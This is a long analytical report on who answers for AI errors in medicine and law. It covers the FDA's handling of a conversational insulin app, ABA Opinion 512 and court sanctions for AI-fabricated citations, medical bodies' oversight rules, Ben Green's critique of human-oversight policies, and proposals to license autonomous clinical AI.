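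*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups, by contrast, want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because they say developers are best equipped to evaluate them. Both groups have an interest in the answer, since a company benefits if a doctor's review counts in its favour, and doctors benefit if that review doesn't make them answerable for a product they can't test. The providers' argument is stronger when software has been through thousands of tests the doctor never saw than when the error is obvious from the patient in front of them.

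The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency", which it thinks implies human-like or general ability. It would rather test specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. A list of tasks at which the software is unreliable would also help a supervising clinician know what to check. The Chamber agrees with the FDA that telling patients to consult a doctor does not make an instruction less directive. But it says the agency needs to give clear criteria for placing products on each axis, or two companies could rate similar software differently.

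### Has the FDA cleared a generative AI device?

Accounts conflict over what the FDA cleared in UpDoc, the insulin app whose clearance letter lists the general duties. In June 2026, the company announced FDA clearance for the product, which it said used patient-facing large language models. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* then described it as the first cleared medical software with such a model. But later in the year, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device, although it had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some form of AI.

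The FDA's records describe UpDoc more modestly than the announcement did. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025) lists it, under number K253281, as a drug dose calculator cleared on 23 December 2025. The clearance summary describes an app that adults with type 2 diabetes can talk or type to, and a "Conversation Service" that collects their blood glucose readings, meals, symptoms and insulin use. Neither that summary nor the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions a language model or generative AI. The decision summary explains that a separate calculation works out the insulin instructions from limits the clinician has set.

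The accounts could both be true if a language model runs the conversation but doesn't choose the dose. The FDA has defined a generative AI device as one in which such models are "integral to the device's output or functionality", and it might not consider a model that only collects information to be integral. Innolitics suggested another possibility in June, that the company was announcing a different clearance that had not yet appeared in the public database. Neither explanation is confirmed. The records show that the FDA cleared a conversational insulin app, but not that it reviewed a generative model. The department's statement is the most direct evidence that the FDA has authorised none.

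UpDoc also shows how oversight can work without a clinician approving each decision. A clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rules for adjusting the dose. The app then gives the patient new instructions under that plan. By default, it can't change a dose by more than 20%. Repeated decreases trigger a clinician review, and if the patient has a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. AESIA's insulin example recommends that a clinician approve each new dose, but the FDA's summaries do not describe this step.

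Limits that the clinician sets beforehand work well when the app calculates by fixed rules, because the clinician can know what it will do with a given reading. They protect less well against a wrong reading. If a patient said "115" and the app recorded "150", the app could apply the clinician's rules correctly and still recommend too much insulin. The patient might notice the wrong number on the screen, but the clinician would probably see it only later in the patient's history, if at all.

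The maker tested the app with patients and clinicians in human-factors studies, and the FDA concluded that they could use it without errors that might compromise safety. The FDA required no clinical trial of the app because the maker relied on its similarity to an earlier insulin calculator called d-Nav. The main new feature was conversation, so the most useful evidence about oversight would be how often the app misrecorded what patients told it and how often they corrected it, but the public summaries include neither figure.

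Patients may already be using generative AI devices, although the FDA has authorised none. An FDA pilot called TEMPO lets companies collect data on certain digital health products in real use without first obtaining authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Innolitics reports that the product is already on the market and that Limbic will use data from its patients to apply for authorisation.

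## The professions' approach: the licensed person remains responsible

The clinician who sets UpDoc's dose limits can lose their medical licence over a careless plan, even though the FDA cleared the app. Professional rules apply to the person, not the product, so the duty is the same whether the software is a cleared device, non-device clinical decision support or a general chatbot. The professions have mostly applied existing duties to AI and written few new ones.

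### The case for holding the professional responsible

Professionals already answer for work done by others. A law partner signs a brief that a junior colleague researched, and an engineer seals drawings that a technician produced. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.3, a lawyer who supervises nonlawyers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that their conduct fits the lawyer's own duties. In 2012 the association changed the rule's title from "Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Nonlawyer Assistance", which made it easier to apply to outside services and software. The lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for any mistake in it, so the client doesn't have to work out whether a person or a program made the mistake.

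Lawyers and doctors also have duties that a software vendor doesn't. A lawyer may have to tell the court about a binding precedent that hurts the client's case, and a doctor has to put the patient's interests first. A vendor owes its customers roughly what the contract and product law require. The threat of losing a licence also gives the professional a personal reason to check the AI's output, which Article 14 of the AI Act does not provide.

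Professional rules also cover uses that product laws miss. The AI Act's high-risk list includes tools that help judges research the law, but not the same tools when lawyers use them. A lawyer who puts a chatbot's invented precedent in a brief has still broken a professional duty.

The comparison with an assistant has limits, though. A partner learns which juniors are careful and can ask them how they found a case. A language model can present an invented case in the same confident tone as a real one, so the partner has to check more of the work directly.

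### Which texts anyone can enforce

Licensing bodies can enforce some professional texts directly. In the US, these include each state's version of the Model Rules and the medical practice laws that state boards apply. In the UK, the General Medical Council (GMC) registers doctors and publishes *Good medical practice*. A doctor who seriously or persistently departs from it can lose their registration.

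Courts can punish lawyers without waiting for a licensing body. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. Some courts now make the duty to check citations explicit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a rule change that requires filings to include verification that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

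Formal opinions have less force because they only interpret the rules. The ABA can't discipline anyone for ignoring its Opinion 512 on generative AI, but a state disciplinary board may well follow its reasoning. Bar regulators in California, Florida, New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania have issued their own opinions or guidance, according to Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework*. The closest equivalent in American medicine is a 2024 policy from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the licensing boards but doesn't license doctors itself.

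The policies of voluntary associations, such as the American Medical Association and the World Medical Association, are the weakest of these texts. A doctor who ignores one has not necessarily broken any rule, although an expert witness might cite it as evidence of good practice.

### What ABA Opinion 512 asks of lawyers

The ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. Muchman (2024), a committee member, writes in a summary for bar examiners that the opinion begins with the duty of competence. Lawyers need not become experts in generative AI, but they must have a reasonable understanding of what each tool they use can and cannot do. The committee thought it too early to say that competent lawyers must use such tools. Muchman calls uncritical reliance on them "almost certainly malpractice".

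The committee said the right amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", so a lawyer who asks a chatbot for ideas has less to verify than one who uses it to review documents. It also accepted that a tool designed for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer's past experience with it gives a reasonable basis for trust.

The opinion's example is a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of long contracts. The lawyer may not have to read them all if they have already tested the tool on a smaller set by reading those contracts and comparing them with the summaries.

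This is a sensible rule, and in one respect it is stricter than Article 26 of the AI Act, which doesn't expressly require a deployer to test a tool before relying on it. But the opinion doesn't specify how large the test should be. If 50 of 1,000 summaries were wrong, a lawyer who checked 50 at random would have about a 7% chance of finding no errors. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how much a missed clause would harm the client.

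Past experience is a less reliable guide than a test. A lawyer who has noticed no mistakes in a year of using a tool may not have checked its output carefully. Tools sold for legal work also make mistakes. A 2025 paper by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library, found that leading AI legal research tools hallucinated (produced false or unsupported material) 17% to 33% of the time. Newer versions may do better, but a federal appeals court warned in *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, that the risk remains even with products from trusted legal technology companies. A lawyer in that case had admitted using CoCounsel, a research tool sold to lawyers.

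Lawyers have much less of this flexibility when the work goes to a court. Before filing, they must review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors, including misleading arguments and the omission of controlling precedent. This follows from the duty of candour, which a lawyer owes to the court as well as the client. A lawyer can't meet that duty by checking only a sample of the citations, however well the tool did in earlier tests.

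The committee also said that managing lawyers at law firms "must establish clear policies" on the permitted uses of generative AI, and that supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers and other staff comply with their professional duties. Training should cover how the tools work, their ethical problems and the protection of confidential information. When a firm uses an outside vendor, its lawyers should check the vendor's credentials and security, much as they would for any outsourced work.

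A lawyer who bills by the hour can charge only for time spent. If it takes 15 minutes to give a tool the information for a pleading, the lawyer may bill those 15 minutes and the time spent reviewing the draft. The client then pays for the checking and gets most of the benefit of the faster drafting. Under a flat fee, each extra hour of checking reduces the lawyer's profit. The committee said a flat fee must also be reasonable, but this requirement limits how much the lawyer can charge and doesn't reward careful review.

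### Sanctions for fabricated citations

In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in Manhattan imposed a $5,000 penalty over a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, now keeps a database of decisions worldwide that deal with hallucinated material. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). In nearly all, the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, but a few involve only alleged AI use. A separate British count by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

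When the legal data company Vaquill (2026) analysed the database in October, lawyers accounted for a minority of the American entries, 587 of 1,492, and people representing themselves for 885. Entries involving American lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026. Only 116 of the 587, about one in five, recorded a professional sanction. The rest include warnings and orders to explain the error. Where an entry listed a sum of money, the median was $3,000.

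Several courts have based the penalty partly on how the lawyer responded once someone noticed the problem. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, decided in February 2026, a federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In June, in *Lnu v. Blanche*, another appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months and ordered each to pay $2,500. It said lesser sanctions might have been enough if they had admitted the AI use and apologised in their motion to correct the filing.

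A correction can show how little someone has checked. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing didn't exist. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases, which were real. His firm already had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff, and he led its AI subcommittee. The court did not sanction the firm but made him pay $2,500 himself. The firm had apparently taken much of the action Opinion 512 sets out for managers, but the lawyer still hadn't compared his argument with the decisions.

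Professional discipline takes longer. In 2025 a Cleveland lawyer cited four nonexistent cases in a federal lawsuit. When the court asked for copies, she sent 1,395 pages of other case law, and she did not admit using AI until the judge questioned her at a hearing. The court imposed a $7,500 penalty that October, and she had paid none of it by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026. The Ohio Supreme Court suspended her indefinitely on 24 November, about a year and a half after the brief, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). The suspension also covered serious neglect of other clients, so the fake citations alone might have led to a lighter punishment.

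Other people can be harmed by the mistake before any of this happens. In New York, a federal judge imposed case-terminating sanctions over false AI citations, which can make a client lose the whole case. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that the judge later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered the AI use. Judges lose time as well, and some have complained that such citations distract them from the merits of their cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

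The database also records one unusually visible kind of error, since anyone can look up a citation and the opposing lawyer has every reason to. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, points out that AI's mistakes also include arguments that quietly hurt the client. A bad contract summary or advice letter may never have a reader outside the office. Even in court, a second professional may not catch the error. Charlotin lists a Georgia case in which both a prosecutor and a judge relied on fabricated or misrepresented decisions, and the trial court's order stood until the state supreme court vacated it in May 2026.

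It is hard to tell how well the sanctions deter. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, observed that the problem persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. The database now shows a decline, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits this largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, better products have reduced cases more than sanctions have, which is a problem for an approach that relies on the user.

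Part of the decline may not be real, because Charlotin often finds cases late. The quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves about 940 from earlier years. Yet Bloomberg Government reported only 712 in the database at the end of December 2025, so he has added more than 200 older cases since then. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way. The database also can't show how often lawyers fail to check, because no one knows how many filings involved AI.

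### What the medical bodies require

Medicine has no equivalent of the opposing lawyer who looks up every citation, so a duty to check beforehand matters more there than in law. The strictest wording is in the World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025), which defines "physician-in-the-loop" to mean that a licensed physician must "review and retain final authority over all AI outputs" before they affect a patient's care. This definition makes the doctor what Baum and Laux call a gate for every output.

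The statement doesn't apply this consistently. In its opening, the association accepts that AI may perform certain well-defined tasks independently, "but always under human accountability". The retinal screening software that the FDA authorised in 2018 would fit that description but not meet the definition, because a health worker can act on its result without a physician's review. The association also doesn't explain what a review involves. A doctor could review an AI summary of a patient's record by reading it carefully, without opening the record to check whether the summary was true.

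The American Medical Association asks less of individual doctors. At its 2026 annual meeting it adopted policies under which transparency, accountability and physician oversight are "essential whenever AI is used in patient care", according to its *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*. The policies mostly set out what the association will demand of others, and they don't explain how a doctor should check a recommendation. The association opposes insurers' use of AI in place of a physician's review in coverage decisions, and it wants regular audits of the software. It will also work with developers and regulators on standards for evidence and explanations in clinical decision support.

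The association's AI principles come somewhat closer. They call for specified points at which a person intervenes in a decision, and for the physician's judgement to come earlier in the patient's care as the potential for harm increases. The ABA similarly holds that checking should vary with the task, but its opinion is more practical because it gives examples.

The Federation of State Medical Boards puts more weight on the doctor's reasons. Under its 2024 policy, a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. The physician should be able to give a rationale for following a recommendation, and doing so without one may fall short of the standard of care even if the patient does well. This is a better test than whether the doctor looked at the output. A board could ask why an antibiotic suited a particular patient, and it would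 not be adequate for the doctor to answer that the software recommended it.

The GMC's approach is the most general of the four but has the most direct legal force. Doctors remain responsible for the decisions they make when they use AI, and the same standards apply as in the rest of their work. *Good medical practice* requires them to work within their competence and to act if inadequate equipment, resources, policies or systems put patients at risk. That would cover an unreliable AI tool or a schedule that leaves no time to check it, but the guidance doesn't require doctors to verify each output.

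| Body | Who can enforce the text | Review of each output | Workload | Power to refuse a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Medical Association | Nobody directly | Required, by a licensed physician | Employers must not use data that AI collects about clinicians to set unrealistic quotas | Opposes making AI use a condition of a licence, participation or payment |
| American Medical Association | Nobody directly | Not required in general, though a physician should oversee AI in patient care | No limit on pace | Whoever mandates a tool should be liable if the mandate prevents others from reducing its risks |
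| Federation of State Medical Boards | State boards, through their own rules | Not required as such, but the physician needs a rationale | Organisations that choose tools should provide training and performance reports | Assumes that the physician chooses whether to use AI |
| General Medical Council | The council itself | Not required; the doctor is responsible for the decision | Doctors must act on unsafe systems and inadequate resources | No specific right to refuse AI |

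The World Medical Association's limit on quotas covers only the data that AI systems capture about clinicians, such as keystrokes and prescribing patterns. A hospital that set a punishing schedule from its ordinary appointment records would not breach it. The clause on mandates doesn't mention employment, so a hospital could apparently require doctors to use an AI tool as part of their job without contradicting the statement.

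The American Medical Association takes a more useful position on mandates in its older policy, H-480.939, which would place liability on whoever has the power to decide. Under this policy, a hospital that required every doctor to use a sepsis tool and forbade them to depart from it would be liable for harm the doctors could not prevent. But the association can only campaign for this, because courts and legislatures decide who is liable.

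Medical bodies also worry that doctors will lose the skills they need to check AI. The American College of Physicians included preventing deskilling in an August position paper, according to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026). The World Medical Association gives more practical detail, saying that healthcare organisations should provide simulation-based refreshers and periodic practice so that clinicians can still do essential tasks without the software. This puts the duty on employers, which is necessary because a doctor can't easily arrange a simulation alone.

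All of these texts depend on having a doctor to hold responsible. Utah is piloting autonomous prescribing. The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, responded in a newspaper article that patients must be able to trust that such technologies are safe, effective and "subject to meaningful oversight" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). If software renews a prescription without a physician's involvement, a medical board has nobody to discipline for failing to check it.

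### Psychology, engineering and computing

The American Psychological Association's ethics code was last amended in 2017, before today's chatbots, but it covers automated test scoring. Psychologists who use an automated service remain responsible for how they apply and interpret the test, and they must choose the service based on evidence that it is valid. The code explicitly gives this second duty to the person selecting the tool, while most of the medical texts leave it to hospitals or developers. The code has no general duty to oversee AI, so a psychologist who uses a chatbot to draft therapy notes has to rely on its broader rules on competence and confidentiality.

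The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) forbids engineers to sign plans that were not prepared under their "direction and control", or that deal with matters in which they lack competence. An engineer who seals an AI-generated bridge design after a quick look would struggle to show that they had directed it. The code contains no separate duty to oversee AI, but if someone overrules an engineer's judgement and endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. NSPE is a voluntary society, but state licensing boards have similar rules about seals.

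Computing has no general licence that a board can revoke. Under the Association for Computing Machinery's 2018 code, members should evaluate systems thoroughly and take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers should reassess them frequently or not deploy it. The code doesn't explicitly require that a person monitor a system or be able to override it. It covers people who build software, whom the legal and medical codes mostly don't cover, but the maximum penalty for violating it is loss of membership.

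### Employers, vendors and the time to check

Professional codes bind only people who hold a licence or membership. A hospital executive who sets the number of appointments may have no licence, and the engineer who decides how prominently to display a warning almost certainly doesn't need one. If a vendor puts the "accept" button at the top and the supporting evidence three screens away, a medical board can discipline the doctor who clicked "accept" but can't order the vendor to change the layout.

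In a recent Delaware case, responsibility fell on a lawyer who had little chance to check the filing. A federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over AI-generated authorities in a brief. One of them, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two. That seems fair, but it depended on the judge's discretion, and the local counsel still has a finding of misconduct against him.

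Professional rules reach managers more readily in law than in medicine. Most states still largely prevent nonlawyers from owning law firms, so the managers who set the pace of work are usually licensed too, and Opinion 512 applies to them. Courts also sometimes act against firms. In *Lnu*, the court imposed a two-year certification requirement on the firm, and Charlotin records a Maine case in which the sanctions included new firm procedures. A state medical board generally has no such power over a hospital's managers. When Melissa Beebe doubted whether she had the authority to depart from a sepsis alert, that was a matter for UC Davis Health, and her nursing licence gave her no power to rewrite its protocol.

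The time checking takes also varies a great deal. Suppose a lawyer would need six hours to write a brief with 30 citations, and an AI tool drafts it in ten minutes. If opening each decision and comparing it with the brief takes six minutes, the checking takes three hours and the lawyer still saves almost half the time. A doctor who receives a one-page summary of a 300-page record can quickly confirm the facts on the page, but to be sure that nothing important is missing, they would have to read the full record, and the summary would then save no time.

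The professions can reasonably reply that checking doesn't have to mean repeating the work. The ABA's contract example shows how a lawyer can test a tool once and then rely on it for similar tasks. Where a mistake would be too dangerous and checking would take too long, the professional shouldn't use the tool. Removing personal responsibility wouldn't give anyone more time to check, and it would leave the client or patient with only the vendor to hold responsible. Medical bodies also accept that doctors shouldn't bear all the responsibility. The World Medical Association wants liability to be "shared and proportional" among developers, organisations and physicians, and American provider groups have asked the FDA to hold developers responsible.

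This reply works best for a lawyer who runs a practice and can stop using a bad tool immediately. For an employed doctor, refusing may mean disobeying the hospital, and the codes help much less with that. The GMC's duty to act on unsafe systems at least gives the doctor grounds for an objection that a manager should take seriously. A doctor who reports in writing that nobody can check an AI summary in a ten-minute appointment may have done what the duty requires, but the hospital could keep using the summaries without lengthening the appointments.

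## Two objections to relying on a human overseer

A hospital that keeps using AI summaries over a doctor's written objection can still tell patients that a doctor reviews every one. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that this kind of reassurance does harm because oversight rules make people comfortable with systems that nobody should be using.

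### Green's argument

Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other documents on how public bodies should combine algorithms with human judgement. The argument has five steps:

1. Governments allow themselves to use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. That condition protects the public only if the person can recognise bad output and correct it.
3. Most research suggests that people can't do this reliably.
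4. The condition therefore leaves the risk largely in place while making officials and the public worry less about it.
5. As a result, agencies adopt algorithms they should have rejected, and front-line staff take the blame for the harm.

Green devotes most of the evidence to the third step and defends it separately for each type of policy. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, and an agency can escape that restriction by adding someone who approves everything. Another fourteen rely on a person's discretion to overrule the algorithm. Green argues that people often overrule it in the wrong cases, and cites American judges who overrode recommendations to release defendants and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The other seven call for "meaningful" oversight, which broadly means that the reviewer can disagree,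 understands the system and considers other information. Green argues that explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

The third step is a claim about reliability, and Green mentions an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. One good result doesn't justify a general rule, but it suggests that how reliably people correct an algorithm depends on the task and the workplace.

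The fourth step is easiest to see in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult its scores if they kept their discretion over the sentence and received a list of concerns about the program. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, since a score can't improve sentencing without changing some sentences. That slightly overstates the problem, because a judge could use a score only to settle close cases. But the court needed evidence that judges can limit a score's influence in this way, and Green found very little.

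For the fifth step, Green uses a case from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the officers. "It wasn't facial recognition that failed," the chief said, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use the system. Disciplining the officers left the system in use.

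Green's argument is strongest against rules that remove another safeguard because a person is present, as Criterion 4 of American device law does. It is weaker against the AI Act, where human oversight is one of several safeguards.

### Proof before use

Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in a public report before using it for high-stakes decisions, rather than simply remove the overseer and let the algorithm run alone. Green would ban some uses outright, including facial recognition by police. For other uses, Green argues that the right arrangement depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes.

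| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm makes all or most of the decision | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

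If the agency wanted people and the algorithm to work together, it would have to test the combination. Green suggests starting with laypeople in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then testing the practitioners who would use the system. The agency could go ahead only if the results suggested that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that people can oversee it. It would also need a plan for monitoring overrides once the system was in use. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Green models this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

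If a city council wanted to buy the CV-ranking tool, Article 27 of the AI Act would require it to describe the recruiter's role, whereas Green's proposal would require it to show that recruiters can perform that role, perhaps in a trial with wrongly ranked CVs. Green would presume that oversight doesn't work until the agency proves otherwise, and this reversal of the burden of proof is the most useful part of the proposal.

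It would also be expensive. A small council could hardly afford two rounds of experiments for each purchase, although several councils might share the results of one trial. Delay is another drawback. While an agency waits for approval, people continue to get officials' decisions, even though Green acknowledges evidence that algorithms can predict some outcomes more accurately and consistently than officials do.

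### What the person is there to do

Detecting errors is only one reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that regulators may want a person to play. A hospital example makes each role easier to recognise.

| Role | Purpose | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors or bias, or adapt the output to an unusual situation | A nurse withholds fluids from a dialysis patient |
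| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Staff monitor patients by hand during an outage |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision legitimate | A doctor explains why a patient needs surgery |
| Dignitary | Respect the person whom the decision affects | A doctor tells a patient in person that treatment has failed |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | A physician signs the prescription |
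| Stand-in | Show that someone is representing human values | The hospital appoints an AI ethics officer |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A drug order waits for a second signature |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | A contract reserves a task for nurses |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | A receptionist helps a patient answer the software's questions |

A person can perform several of these roles well without correcting any errors. A second signature slows an order down even if neither signer reads it, and a physician who signs a prescription is answerable for it whether or not they had time to check it. If a rule requires "human oversight" without naming a role, an organisation can appoint someone to an easy role and take credit for a harder one, such as correcting errors.

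Crootof and colleagues therefore want policymakers to state which role they intend the person to play. The role determines what the person needs and how to tell whether the arrangement works. Planting errors would be a fair way to test a corrective role, but not to find out whether a patient felt respected. Article 14 of the AI Act comes fairly close to naming its roles, since its purpose is to reduce risks and it requires a way to stop the system. The World Medical Association's rule that a physician must review every output is less clear, because its purpose could be to catch errors or to make sure that someone is responsible for them.

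Confusing those two purposes is particularly unfair to the reviewer. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) classifies the ways these arrangements fail and finds that the causes are often beyond the person's control. It criticises UK and EU law for focusing on certain arrangements that may not achieve what legislators want, and warns against "scapegoating" the person involved.

Crootof and colleagues use the term "MABA-MABA trap" for the habit of adding a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses. The abbreviation comes from old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Such lists imply that combining the two will give the strengths of both, but the combination can also create new problems, such as automation bias. They propose regulating the whole arrangement, including the design of the technology and the organisation around it, and look to railways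 and nuclear reactors for lessons. The three disagree sharply about how useful algorithms are, and they take no position on whether people or algorithms should make a given decision.

### When the software outperforms its reviewer

Green points out that agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions. Green recommends more care in adopting algorithms. Some writers on medicine start from a similar observation but conclude that a system that outperforms its human reviewer should work without one.

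Ezekiel Emanuel of the University of Pennsylvania, Abe Baker-Butler, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and the health technology executive Neal Khosla made this case in JAMA in August 2026. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, they argue that generative AI already matches or outperforms physicians at five tasks: getting relevant information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They add that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also tends to be better than the two together. The Khoslas may profit if autonomous medical AI spreads, but that doesn't determine whether the argument is sound.

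A required approval can make care worse. Suppose software is right in 95 of 100 cases, and the doctor reviewing them corrects three of the five errors but also changes seven correct recommendations. The final decision is then right in only 91 cases. According to Physicians Practice (2026), the JAMA article attributes this partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust accurate algorithmic advice, which is strongest among highly trained experts.

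Counting cases leaves out how serious each mistake is. If the three corrected errors would have killed patients and the seven spoiled recommendations each led only to an unnecessary blood test, the review was well worth having. A reviewer who is less accurate overall can also have information the software lacks. Adam Hart had seen the catheter, so he didn't need to be better than the Nevada alarm at predicting sepsis.

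Emanuel and Baker-Butler expect this advantage to shrink. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), a reply published by the physician Robert Wachter, they say that AI can already question patients directly and get more information from them than doctors do. That would help with a patient who can describe her dialysis treatment, but an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure might not be able to answer questions.

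Required approval also limits how many patients can get care. Alon Bergman of the University of Pennsylvania told Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, that AI that helps existing clinicians can't make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians, because the number of clinicians limits the gain. Software that handles some cases alone could make up for the shortage. Someone who now waits weeks or drives for hours might get an online visit with an AI system, which would pass serious cases to a person.

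### Licensing software as a clinician

Without a doctor's approval in each case, something else has to show that the software is fit to practise. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, propose a licence modelled on the ones clinicians hold. They think the FDA's device rules suit narrow products better than language models with many uses. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* says that one company may build such a model, a second adapt it and a third extend it, and that it is unclear which of them is accountable.

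Their licence would not abolish supervision, since they are thinking of the licences held by nurse practitioners and physician assistants as well as doctors. Liability would depend on how independently the software works. According to Medical Dialogues, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for restricted or high-risk functions, and the developer for lower-risk functions that the software performs with some autonomy.

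Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel go further in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), which deals with software that makes decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. As Bergman explained to Penn LDI, the software would have to meet these conditions:

- It scores at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialty exams.
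- It then treats a set number of patients under supervision, with clinicians reviewing its cases.
- Its licence covers a defined scope in a particular setting, which might allow it to take histories and recommend next steps but not to prescribe alone.
- The licence expires after one or two years unless renewed, and monitoring continues throughout.

Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, to run the scheme. A hospital would still have to test the software on its own patients. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning tool, to show that a vendor's good results may not carry over to a given hospital.

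The exam is probably the least informative of these conditions, because a written question includes the relevant facts, which a sick patient may not provide. The supervised period is a much better test, but it relies on clinicians to recognise the software's errors, and part of the case for autonomy is that they do this badly. Clinicians who review finished cases without time pressure and know how the patients fared should do better than a doctor approving orders between appointments, but the regulator would still need to check that they do.

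A licence could be much weaker under a model bill that the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, wrote for state legislatures. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa without success. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a company would first receive a two-year provisional licence. To keep practising, its software would have to perform at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state didn't decide on the application within 90 days, the company would get the provisional licence automatically on its own sworn statement. An understaffed agency could therefore license software that nobody had examined.

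Some critics of the device rules don't want AI to be licensed. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Delivery* argues against licensing products that practise independently and prefers voluntary alternative routes through device regulation. Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) called the Bressman proposal "a clever thought experiment" in an accompanying editorial. The American Medical Association, whose chief executive insists that physicians stay in the loop, published a framework in October under which AI must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*). The FDA is considering competency tests of its own but hasn't settled whether to compare software with a median clinician or with the consensus of an expert panel, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*.

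### Is anyone owed a human decision?

Testing competence would not satisfy people who believe that humans should make certain decisions however accurate the software is. They argue that an algorithm applies rules its makers fixed in advance, and that a person's circumstances may not fit any of them. Green cites the philosophical argument that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. For example, a judge sentencing a defendant has to decide what the defendant deserves, which can't be settled by a more accurate prediction of rearrest. Research also suggests that people find it dehumanising when an algorithm evaluates them.

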